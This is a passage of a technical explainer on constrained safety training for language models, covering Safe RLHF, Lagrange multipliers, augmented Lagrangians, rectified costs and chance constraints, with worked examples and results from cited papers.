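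The bound shrinks slowly as ν decreases because ν is under a square root. In a favourable case with one constraint, where M, μ₀, κ₀, κ₁ and both sums of multipliers equal 1, the bound is 6√ν. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 would then require ν to be below three millionths.

The theorem also assumes exact minimisation and doesn't account for sampling error. A second result allows approximate minimisation and noisy estimates of the violation during the search. It applies to the minimiser at the best multiplier the search visited, which may not be the model from the last round.

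The experiments support the main prediction. As Elenter and colleagues increased the richness of their network, the last models' constraint violations fell by up to a factor of ten. The experiments used a two-layer network and a small dataset, so they provide little evidence about the size of the violation in a large language model.

### Drawing a model at random

An older remedy is to save the model from every round and draw one at random for each request. The average harm of this mixture is easy to bound. Each round adds the overshoot times the step size to the multiplier, so the total overshoot can't exceed the final multiplier divided by the step size. The average overshoot is therefore at most

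final multiplier / (step size × number of rounds)

In the example with three models, the multiplier never exceeds 3.5, so after 300 rounds the average overshoot is at most 0.012. More rounds bring it as close to zero as the company wants.

Chamon and colleagues extend this argument to a guarantee for the whole distribution by adding the sampling error ζ. Their theorem covers the mixture, not the last model. Each round must minimise the Lagrangian to within a fixed error ρ. Without some condition of this kind, the multiplier could grow forever and the bound would be useless. The theorem does not apply if training alternates small steps on the model and the multiplier, as it usually does for large networks. Chamon and colleagues report good results when they update the multiplier only once per pass through the data.

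Storing hundreds of large networks is impractical, but Cotter and colleagues show that a few are enough. After training, the developer measures the loss and the violations of each saved model. A linear program then finds the probabilities of using each model that give the lowest average loss while keeping the average violations within a tolerance. With m constraints, at most m + 1 models need a nonzero probability. In the example, the program would give A probability 1/3 and B probability 2/3.

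Cotter and colleagues tested this on census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The classifier had to recognise high earners among women, men, Black people and white people at no less than 95% of the overall rate. The table shows the results on test data for the two groups that the unconstrained classifier served worst:

| Classifier | Models used | Error rate | Women | Black people |
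|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Uniform draw from saved models | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Draw chosen by the linear program | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The three-model mixture met all four limits on the training data and narrowly missed two of them on the test data. Cotter and colleagues' theorem assumes a procedure that nearly minimises every Lagrangian, but their experiments used ordinary gradient training, which is not guaranteed to do this for non-convex problems.

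A mixture affects users differently depending on when the company makes the draw. Suppose harm is the share of harmful answers. If the company draws between A and B for each request, 10% of all answers are harmful. If it draws once for each user, a third of users get a model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time. If it draws once before release, there is a one in three chance that everyone gets that model. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on a mixture can be dangerous for this reason. Elenter and colleagues add that randomisation makes a model's decisions harder to explain.

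### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian can make the best feasible model the minimiser, so that training has no need for a mixture. It adds a squared penalty, with a weight α, to the usual one. If g is the amount by which a model exceeds the limit, the penalty is

λg + αg² when g ≥ −λ/(2α), and −λ²/(4α) otherwise

The squared term penalises large violations more heavily, and the second case caps how much being under the limit can lower the objective. In the example, with λ = 10/3 and α = 25, the objective for A is now 0.67 + 1 = 1.67. For B, being under the limit lowers the objective by only 0.11, instead of 0.33, which gives 0.89. The objective for C is still 0.8, so C is the minimiser. Because C is exactly at the limit, the multiplier stops changing and training stays at C.

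*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that this approach closes the duality gap under mild conditions, even for non-convex problems. It also proves that the models become feasible on the training sample as training continues, without averaging or randomisation, so the result covers the last model of a long enough run. But the multipliers must approach the dual optimum, and each round must minimise the augmented Lagrangian over all possible weights, with an error that goes to zero. This minimisation requirement is stricter than the mixture theorem's, which allows a fixed error, and developers cannot check whether it holds for a neural network.

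As before, sampling error adds at most ζ, so the true harm is at most the limit plus ζ. The bound on the loss has no ν term, so more data could in principle bring the loss as close to the optimum as the company wants. However, the bound grows with the multipliers and the penalty weight that the sample requires. In the previous section's two-model counterexample, the better model misses a sample limit by less and less as the sample grows. Excluding it would take ever larger weights, so the bound would never become small.

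In a test on COMPAS by Boero and colleagues, changing a defendant's recorded gender changed 7.6% of the predictions made by the ordinary method's last model and 1.5% of those made by the augmented method's last model. A random draw from the ordinary method's models did about as well as the augmented method's last model.

Lu and colleagues apply the idea to constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts step by step and must keep its expected total costs within limits. Finding the best policy is a non-convex problem, but it becomes linear if one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. They use this to prove that the final policy comes within ε of both the best reward and the limits after about 1/ε² rounds, provided the error in solving round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t².

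Lu and colleagues also construct a solver that is accurate enough when the policy is a table with an entry for every state and action. It needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many. A similar result holds for log-linear policies, which are simple models based on fixed features, if those features can represent the required policies closely. For neural networks, they report only experiments on simulated control tasks, where the method performed about as well as established ones. The theorem does not cover a language model's final policy.

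### Optimistic updates for language models

Training can also circle around the solution instead of jumping between two models. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise xy while the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 from x = 1 and y = 0, they move to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and spiral outwards, getting about 0.5% further from the solution with each step.

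In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use this kind of example to explain why standard training can be unstable. They propose an optimistic update, which acts on a prediction of the next gradient. In their experiments, the multiplier's update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the overshoot has fallen from 4 points to 3, the update uses 2 instead of 3, so the multiplier's rise slows before the model reaches the limit. Over many rounds, these updates add up to a multiplier that depends on the current overshoot as well as the accumulated one, much like a PID update.

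Li and colleagues prove that the last model converges to the optimum, and that its distance from the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The theorem assumes that every update finds the exact best distribution over answers for each prompt. It also requires some policy to meet the limits with a margin, and the starting model to give every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

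For a network with a finite set of weights, the proof allows inexact updates but guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The last model could therefore still violate the constraint slightly. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the errors in the updates and on the probability of the least likely answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that probability must be below 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹ for answers of 100 tokens. The theorem therefore gives no practical figure for how far a chat model might exceed its limit.

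In a toy problem with two possible answers, the standard method kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged. Li and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters using each method. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, while the standard version ended up less safe. Li and colleagues chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the comparison shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that a well-tuned standard method would fail.

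### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier's updates altogether. They maximise

expected reward − λ · max(expected cost − limit, 0)

with a λ that the developer fixes before training. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this rectified penalty gives no credit for being under the limit. In the example with three models, a weight of 5 gives A a total of 1, B a total of 1 and C a total of 0.8, so C wins. Any weight above 4 gives the same result. With a weight of 3, A would win with a total of 0.6, so the developer still has to choose a large enough number.

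Pandit and colleagues prove that an optimal model exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward. The result applies to a single model, without averaging over rounds, but it assumes that training finds an exact optimum.

The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the best feasible model has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can be negative, the stated weight may be too small. For example, let R be 1 and ε be 0.1, so that λ is 10. A model with a reward of 1 that exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than ε, scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and beats a feasible model with a reward of −1. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε repairs the proof.

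In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment rather than calculating R. When they fixed λ at 30, all the answers they plotted were in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. At an exact optimum, increasing a weight that is already large enough to enforce the limit would make no difference, so the drop in helpfulness suggests either that training did not reach the optimum or that the smaller weights were not enforcing the limit.

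On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, the trained model gave 106 safe answers. A model trained with Safe RLHF, the standard method with an adjustable multiplier, gave 22. Pandit and colleagues judged the answers with their own cost model. They had also replaced the cost model used in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

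Pandit and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for guaranteeing safety only on average across training iterations, and argue that preventing jailbreaks requires a guarantee for each instance. Their own theorem gives a guarantee that does not average over iterations but still averages over prompts and answers. They acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

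## How is a safety constraint imposed on a language model?

Developers can impose a safety constraint on a language model by training a second model to score harm, then using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average score during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach as Safe RLHF. Many later methods solve the same constrained problem in different ways.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

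In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer overall. This choice is hard if the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore had labellers rank the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Before ranking, the labellers marked each answer as safe or harmful, and a safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm.

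Splitting the question made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. But they still disagreed on about a third of safety judgements, which limits how precisely any model trained on these labels can measure harm.

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. Its training loss for each pair is

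−ln σ(R(better answer) − R(worse answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers the first answer is σ of the difference in scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the reward has no natural zero.

The cost model C does need a zero, because the constraint needs a limit that means something. Its loss for a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ has extra terms for the safety labels:

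−ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the model to rank answers, while the others push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. As a result, σ(C) estimates the probability that a labeller would call the answer harmful. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50% and a cost of −3 to about 5%. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier instead, training reduced harm much less.

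### From every answer to the average answer

Equation 9 of the Safe RLHF paper sets out the original goal:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every training prompt x and every answer y that the model generates

This is a pointwise constraint, and it applies to each answer as well as each prompt. Equation 10 replaces it with an expected constraint:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

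The developer chooses the number d. Dai and colleagues write that guaranteeing the safety of all possible answers is "not straightforward using RL methods". Reinforcement learning estimates averages from sampled answers, and a sample can't rule out a harmful answer that it doesn't contain. A more basic obstacle is that a standard language model gives every possible string of text some positive probability, so unless the developer blocks unlikely words, a single harmful string breaks the original constraint that every answer be safe.

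The limit d is meant to control how often the model gives harmful answers, but it only limits the average score. For example, if 80% of answers score −6 and the other 20% are harmful and score +9, the average is −3, so the model meets a limit of −3.

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues trained on a mixture of safety-related and ordinary prompts and changed the proportions every round. Adding more ordinary prompts would usually lower the average cost without making any answer safer.

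### The training loop

The Lagrangian is E[R] − λ(E[C] + d). The developer is now maximising a reward instead of minimising a loss, so the penalty has a minus sign and the best multiplier is the one that makes the maximum of the Lagrangian as small as possible. Training repeats three steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, adjusts the language model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ) minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
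3. The multiplier changes according to a moving average of the cost: the new ln λ is ln λ + αλ(average cost + d), where α is the step size.

Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04, the average cost is −1 and the limit is −3. The cost exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ rises to about 1.08. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but makes a small multiplier grow slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same overshoot raises λ by only 0.0008, about a hundredth as much.

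Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier, but the drift penalty isn't divided, so its weight relative to the reward increases with λ. At λ = 9, that relative weight is five times what it is at λ = 1. The theory below assumes a Lagrangian with a fixed drift penalty, which isn't exactly what the loop optimises.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that gives both harmful and harmless answers. They ran the whole process three times, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models each time. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that led the model to give harmful answers, which is called red teaming, and added the successful ones to the training prompts. For example, the model from the first round refused to judge officials by race when asked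 directly, but wrote a Python program that did so. The final model refused both requests.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New red-team prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful answers | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Cost model's accuracy at ranking answers by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

On the evaluation set, human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

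The 2.45% figure is a measurement and does not follow from the limit of −3. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts that were not in the training data, and a tenth of the red-team prompts. These were similar to the training prompts, and all the conversations in the study had a single turn. The result is therefore little evidence about how the model behaves in long conversations or under new kinds of attack.

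The improvement also reflects three rounds of new prompts and labels, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed. A comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models to maximise R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Harmlessness suffered at the two lowest weights and helpfulness at the three highest. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the improvements to be smaller than those of Safe RLHF.

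This result is surprising in theory. When a problem is convex, the right fixed weight gives the same answer as a constraint, and the next part shows that this problem is convex over all policies. The advantage may come from the path training takes, from the change in the drift penalty, or from gaps in the grid, which had nothing between 2 and 5. The comparison is good evidence that an adjustable multiplier is easier to tune, but weaker evidence that it reaches results no fixed weight can.

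The cost model is another weak point. Its classification accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points in the second round, when the red-team prompts were introduced, and barely recovered. In the final round it misclassified about 14% of test answers, nearly six times the 2.45% harm rate that labellers measured on a different set of answers. The constraint limits only the cost model's scores, and a cost model with this error rate could miss several times as much harm as the labellers found.

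### Why there is no duality gap over all policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each prompt. Suppose for now that the company could choose any policy, not only those that a particular network can represent. With the drift penalty included, its problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here r is the reward, c is the cost and τ is the limit. The policy is π, and π_ref is the reference model that training starts from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers.

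The expected reward and cost are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL term is convex, so a mixture of two policies diverges from the reference model no more than the two do on average. The problem is therefore convex. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that it has no duality gap under Slater's condition.

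The KL term also provides the strict convexity that primal recovery needs. Each multiplier therefore has only one best policy, and at the best multiplier that policy solves the constrained problem.

The best policy has an explicit formula. For a single prompt, let s(y) = r(y) − λc(y) and define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

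s(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Now take any policy π. Leaving out the constant λτ, its Lagrangian is the average of s minus the drift penalty. Substituting the formula for s gives

E[s] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the right-hand side is largest when π is π_λ. The best policy's probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by the exponential of (reward − λ × cost)/β and then rescaled to sum to 1.

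For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful or a harmless answer. The harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the harmless one has 0 for both, and β is 0.1. The odds of the harmful answer are then exp((1 − λ)/0.1) to 1.

| Multiplier | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 1.8% |
| 1.46 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% |

A limit of 1% requires a multiplier of about 1.46. A multiplier just 4% lower allows almost twice as much harm.

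The exponential is never zero, so the best policy can still give every answer that the reference model could give. If the reference model can produce harmful answers, training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the exact solution to equation 10, with the drift penalty included, always violates equation 9.

The formula also applies the same multiplier to every prompt. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the harmful answer has a reward of 2 instead of 1. To keep the overall harm rate at 1%, the multiplier must rise to about 1.73. The best policy then gives harmful answers to 94% of the rare prompts and only 0.07% of the others. This is the correct solution to the optimisation problem, because the constraint limits only the overall harm rate and harmful answers earn more reward on the rare prompts.

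### Finding the multiplier before training

The formula also lets a developer compute the best multiplier without training the language model at all. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian gives the function that the dual problem minimises:

D(λ) = β · E[ln Z(x)] + λτ

For each prompt, Z is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's answers, and the developer can estimate it from samples. D is convex and has one variable per constraint, so it is easy to minimise. Its slope is the limit minus the expected cost of π_λ. At the minimum, either the expected cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero.

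Huang and colleagues use this in their one-shot method. They sample and score answers from the reference model, find the multiplier that minimises D, and then train the language model once with that multiplier fixed. They train it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. The combined score r − λc determines how likely each answer is to be labelled the better one.

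They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They tried eight constraints, each requiring the average safety score to improve on the reference model's by a different margin. The trained models nearly met the constraints, and their measured improvements were close to the predicted ones. Because the same cost model provided the scores for training and for this measurement, the match shows that the method reaches its target score, but not that the answers are safe. In a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of the methods compared.

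The estimated multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than 100 answers per prompt. A likely reason is that the exponential gives most of the weight to the safest and most helpful answers, which a small sample often misses. Overestimating the multiplier makes the model more cautious than necessary, so it becomes less helpful but not less safe.

Errors in the scores are more dangerous. Huang and colleagues prove that the true average safety score misses its target by at most an amount proportional to the learned safety model's error. The theorem assumes that the truly best policy also meets the constraint according to the learned model, an assumption that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticises as hard to verify. The bound also depends on the safety model's error on the reference model's answers. Training can make rare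 answers common, so a safety model that is accurate on the reference model's answers may be much less accurate on the trained model's answers.

### What changes when the policy is a network

In practice a company can choose only among the policies a network can produce, and it does so by adjusting the network's weights. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their answers, so the problem is no longer convex in the weights, and the argument for a zero duality gap no longer applies.

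*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) examines how much is lost by optimising over the policies a network can represent instead of all policies. Its bounds depend on the parametrisation gap, which measures how closely the network can imitate the ideal policies. The duality gap is at most proportional to the parametrisation gap, and the error in the constraint is at most proportional to its square root. Making the bound on the constraint error ten times smaller therefore requires a parametrisation gap a hundred times smaller. The bound by Elenter and colleagues has a similar square root, and both papers' bounds depend on a gap of unknown size.

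The one-shot method finds the best multiplier for the ideal policy, which may not be the best multiplier for the network. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* instead uses an iterative method, which trains the network for the current multiplier, measures the network's own cost, updates the multiplier and trains again. In the paper's experiments, the one-shot method missed its thresholds by more than the iterative method did. However, the iterative method requires more training for every update of the multiplier.

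Other work tries to make each round cheaper. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* needs only two models, because it rearranges the formula for the best policy. Let π_r be a model trained only for helpfulness. For two answers to the same prompt, the formula implies

c(y₁) − c(y₂) = (β/λ) · [ln(π_r(y₁)/π_λ(y₁)) − ln(π_r(y₂)/π_λ(y₂))]

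The more harmful an answer is, the more the constrained model must lower its probability relative to the helpful model. Z cancels when two answers are compared because it is the same for both, so training can adjust the constrained model directly until these reductions match people's harm rankings, without a separate cost model. People also judge whether a sample of the model's answers is safe, and the algorithm uses their judgments to update the multiplier.

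The method bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation, but only for a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds. The bounds also treat each prompt-answer pair as a separate entry in a table. They require preference data that covers the answers the policies give, and one factor in them grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs. Text allows so many pairs that the bounds give no useful figure for a chat model. The paper leaves neural-network policies to future work because the problem can then be non-convex.

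Its experiments also use simplified versions of the algorithm. One fixes the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another adjusts the multiplier but uses a cost model from Safe RLHF instead of people, so it needs the extra model again. The final Safe RLHF model still scored better on test prompts from its own dataset, although training it takes more memory.

Li and colleagues continue research on this formulation with optimistic updates. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* continues it with a method that also learns from pairs of answers and maximises one objective while keeping others above chosen thresholds.

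### Rejecting answers instead of pricing them

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) return to the requirement that Dai and colleagues gave up. In *The Perfect Blend*, they maximise the reward on condition that answers satisfy every constraint with probability 1. Judges check each answer. Some are simple programs that check, for example, whether a maths solution is correct. Others are language models that look for safety violations or unnecessary refusals.

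In one version of the method, an answer that passes every check receives a reward between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that it is better than a baseline answer. An answer that fails any check receives 0 however helpful it is, and good answers elsewhere can't make up for it. The method is not Lagrangian, because it has no multiplier. A multiplier sets how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, so a sufficiently helpful answer can still score well despite being harmful.

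Xu and colleagues also sort prompts into tasks, such as general chat and harmful requests, and give each task its own judges and reward model. They argue that a blend of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary prompts but lead to risky answers in dangerous situations. Separating the tasks makes it harder for the model to concentrate harm on a few rewarding prompts, as the best policy did in the earlier example.

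For the version with zero rewards, they prove that the probability of a violation shrinks towards zero as training continues, under assumptions that include the existence of a policy with no violations. Some violations may remain after any finite amount of training. The stricter constraint removes the trade-off between reward and harm, but the probability is still averaged over training prompts and counts only the violations detected by a judge, which can be wrong.

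It is less clear how far developers use explicit constraints in the models they release. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using red-team prompts in RLHF, which changes the training data without setting a limit on harm. They also cite Meta's work on Llama 2 as an example of balancing reward and cost with weights adjusted by hand. Xu and colleagues used constrained training on a Llama 3.0 model with 70 billion parameters, mainly with open-source data. The model beat a PPO-trained version by 7.4% on a general chat benchmark. This shows that constrained training can work on a large model, but it isn't evidence that Meta trains its released models this way.

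## How much harm can a constraint on the average permit?

A constraint on the average harm score can permit most of a model's answers to be harmful, if the safe ones score far enough below zero. If scores can't be negative, the limit caps the share of seriously harmful answers, though often at a much higher level than one would expect from the limit. If each answer scores 1 when harmful and 0 when harmless, the average is the share of answers that are harmful, but those answers can still all fall on one topic or one group of users.

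### When safe answers offset harmful ones

The cost model in Safe RLHF gives harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. Suppose 95% of a model's answers score −2 and 5% score +20. The average cost is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 20 = −0.9, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in twenty is very harmful.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Its example has two answers, with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, but half the answers are unsafe.

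If safe answers score −10 and harmful ones +5, a limit of zero on the average score permits two thirds of answers to be harmful. A stricter limit of −3 still permits almost 70% to be harmful if the harmful answers score just above zero.

Because safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average, training can meet the limit by making refusals more emphatic, without fixing the harmful answers. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −2 to −6 reduces the average as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from +2 to −2. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training puts less weight on reducing harm.

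Peng and colleagues tested this with Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues had used. They chose training prompts on which its average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

### What Markov's inequality guarantees

A limit on the average is more informative if no score can be negative. Suppose the company rates the harm in each answer from 0 (none) to 1 (catastrophic) and limits the average to 0.01. Answers that score at least t contribute at least t times their share to the average. Their share is therefore at most the average divided by t, which is Markov's inequality:

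P(harm ≥ t) ≤ E[harm] / t

Under the company's limit of 0.01 on the average score, at most 1% of answers can score 1, at most 2% can score 0.5 or more, and at most 10% can score 0.1 or more. If the company considers anything above 0.1 unacceptable, up to 10% of answers can be unacceptable, ten times the 1% that the limit seems to allow.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) show in *Beyond Average Safety* that this bound is almost exact. For any limit μ on the average, any higher threshold τ, and any frequency α with ατ < μ, they construct a non-negative quantity that is slightly above τ with probability α and zero otherwise, and whose average meets the limit (Proposition 2.1). In the company's case, 9.9% of answers could score 0.101 and the rest 0, which gives an average of 0.009999.

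The proposition shows that such a model is possible, not that training will produce one. But training can increase reward by using up the permitted harm on the prompts where harmful answers earn the most. In the previous section's example, the best policy gave harmful answers to 94% of the rare prompts where those answers earned the most reward.

A company can also use Markov's inequality to choose the limit on the average. To guarantee that at most 1% of answers score 0.1 or more, it can limit the average to 0.001. But this also rules out some models that meet the target, such as one whose answers all score 0.002.

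The inequality doesn't apply directly to negative scores, but if no score is below −10, adding 10 to each score makes it apply. With a limit of zero, the average of the shifted scores is at most 10, and a score of 5 becomes 15. At most 10/15 of answers can therefore score 5 or more, which is the two thirds in the earlier example.

### What a 1% harm rate means in use

When each answer scores 1 if harmful and 0 otherwise, the average is the harm rate. With a million prompts a day, a model at a 1% limit gives 10,000 harmful answers, or about seven a minute. The worst-case bound for 10,000 prompts in the section on constrained learning theory allows a true rate of 2.5%, or 25,000 harmful answers a day.

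The limit also doesn't restrict who receives those answers. If 50,000 users each send 20 prompts a day, 500 of them could receive only harmful answers.

Failures cluster in practice. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, a model trained with Safe RLHF gave many safe and helpful answers to ordinary prompts, but unsafe answers to 98 of 120 jailbreak prompts. Setting separate limits for different kinds of prompt helps only with the kinds the company has thought of.

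A 0/1 score also doesn't measure severity. A model that produced 10,000 working pieces of malware a day instead of 10,000 insults would have the same harm rate.

### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues address this with Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with C⁺ = max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In the example with costs of −2 and +20, the average rises from −0.9 to 1, and making the safe answers safer can't reduce it.

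The fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues averages the costs and then replaces a negative result with zero, so with a limit of zero it would not penalise this model at all. RePO removes the negative costs before averaging, so it does penalise the model.

RePO returns to the requirement that Dai and colleagues relaxed, a cost of at most zero for every answer to every training prompt. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, apart from cases with probability zero. The requirement is therefore equivalent to E[C⁺] = 0, and Peng and colleagues rewrite the problem as

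minimise over policies the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R] + β · KL + λ · E[C⁺]

where R is the reward and KL is the drift from the starting model.

The weight λ behaves differently from an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Since E[C⁺] can't be negative, no model can meet the limit of zero with a margin, so Slater's condition fails. The weight also never falls, because after each batch training adds the average positive cost times a step size to λ.

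The equivalence holds only if λ can grow without bound, but Peng and colleagues capped it in their experiments, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B. With λ capped, training can still favour a slightly harmful answer if its reward is high enough.

In each round, RePO separates safe answers from unsafe ones. For the safe answers it only tries to increase the reward, while for the unsafe ones it also tries to reduce the cost. The table compares the results with those of Safe RLHF:

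| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

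The Safe RLHF rows show that low-cost answers can offset unsafe ones on real prompts. On Llama 3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of the answers unsafe. RePO reduced this share to 8.5%, with a higher average reward than Safe RLHF.

The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because it also supplied the training signal. GPT-4o rated only 72% of answers safe, compared with the cost model's 96%. But GPT-4o judged answers to mostly different prompts, so the change of judge isn't the only reason for the gap.

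RePO still limits an average over the model's answers to training prompts, but it counts negative costs as zero. This average is 0.2 whether 1% of answers have a cost of +20 or 20% have a cost of +1, if no other answers have a positive cost. Because none of the averaged values is negative, Markov's inequality now applies, so an average of 0.2 means that at most 20% of answers have a cost of 1 or more. But the inequality gives no useful cap on the share of answers with costs only slightly above zero.

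### Limiting how many examples get worse

A chance constraint directly limits how often bad cases occur. Entesari and Fazlyab apply one to the fine-tuning of a safety-trained model for a new task. The fine-tuning can undo the safety training, especially if the new data contain harmful examples.

Their method uses a set of safety examples, each a prompt with a safe answer. For each example, the degradation is

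D = ln π₀(y|x) − ln π(y|x)

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the current one. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less likely. The constraint says that at most a fraction α of the examples may have a degradation above τ. In the main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1.

Gradient descent can't work with this constraint directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of violations unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp:

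max(1 + β(D − τ), 0)

The ramp is never negative, and it is greater than 1 for every example above the threshold. So if its average is at most α, the fraction of examples above the threshold is also at most α.

With the paper's choice of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to max(10D, 0). The constraint then requires the average positive degradation to be at most 0.005. Like RePO's constraint, this limits an average of positive parts, and the 5% guarantee is Markov's bound, 0.005/0.1.

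The ramp is much stricter than the original chance constraint. With 5,000 safety examples, the chance constraint allows 250 to degrade by any amount, whereas 25 examples that each degrade by 1 are enough to reach the ramp's limit.

#### Correcting the gradient

Let g be the average of the ramp minus α, so that a model with g ≤ 0 meets the constraint. At each step, training finds the direction that improves the new task fastest, −∇L, where L is the task loss. If that direction doesn't raise g faster than a permitted rate of −κg, training uses it unchanged. Otherwise, training subtracts λ∇g from it, with

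λ = (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖²

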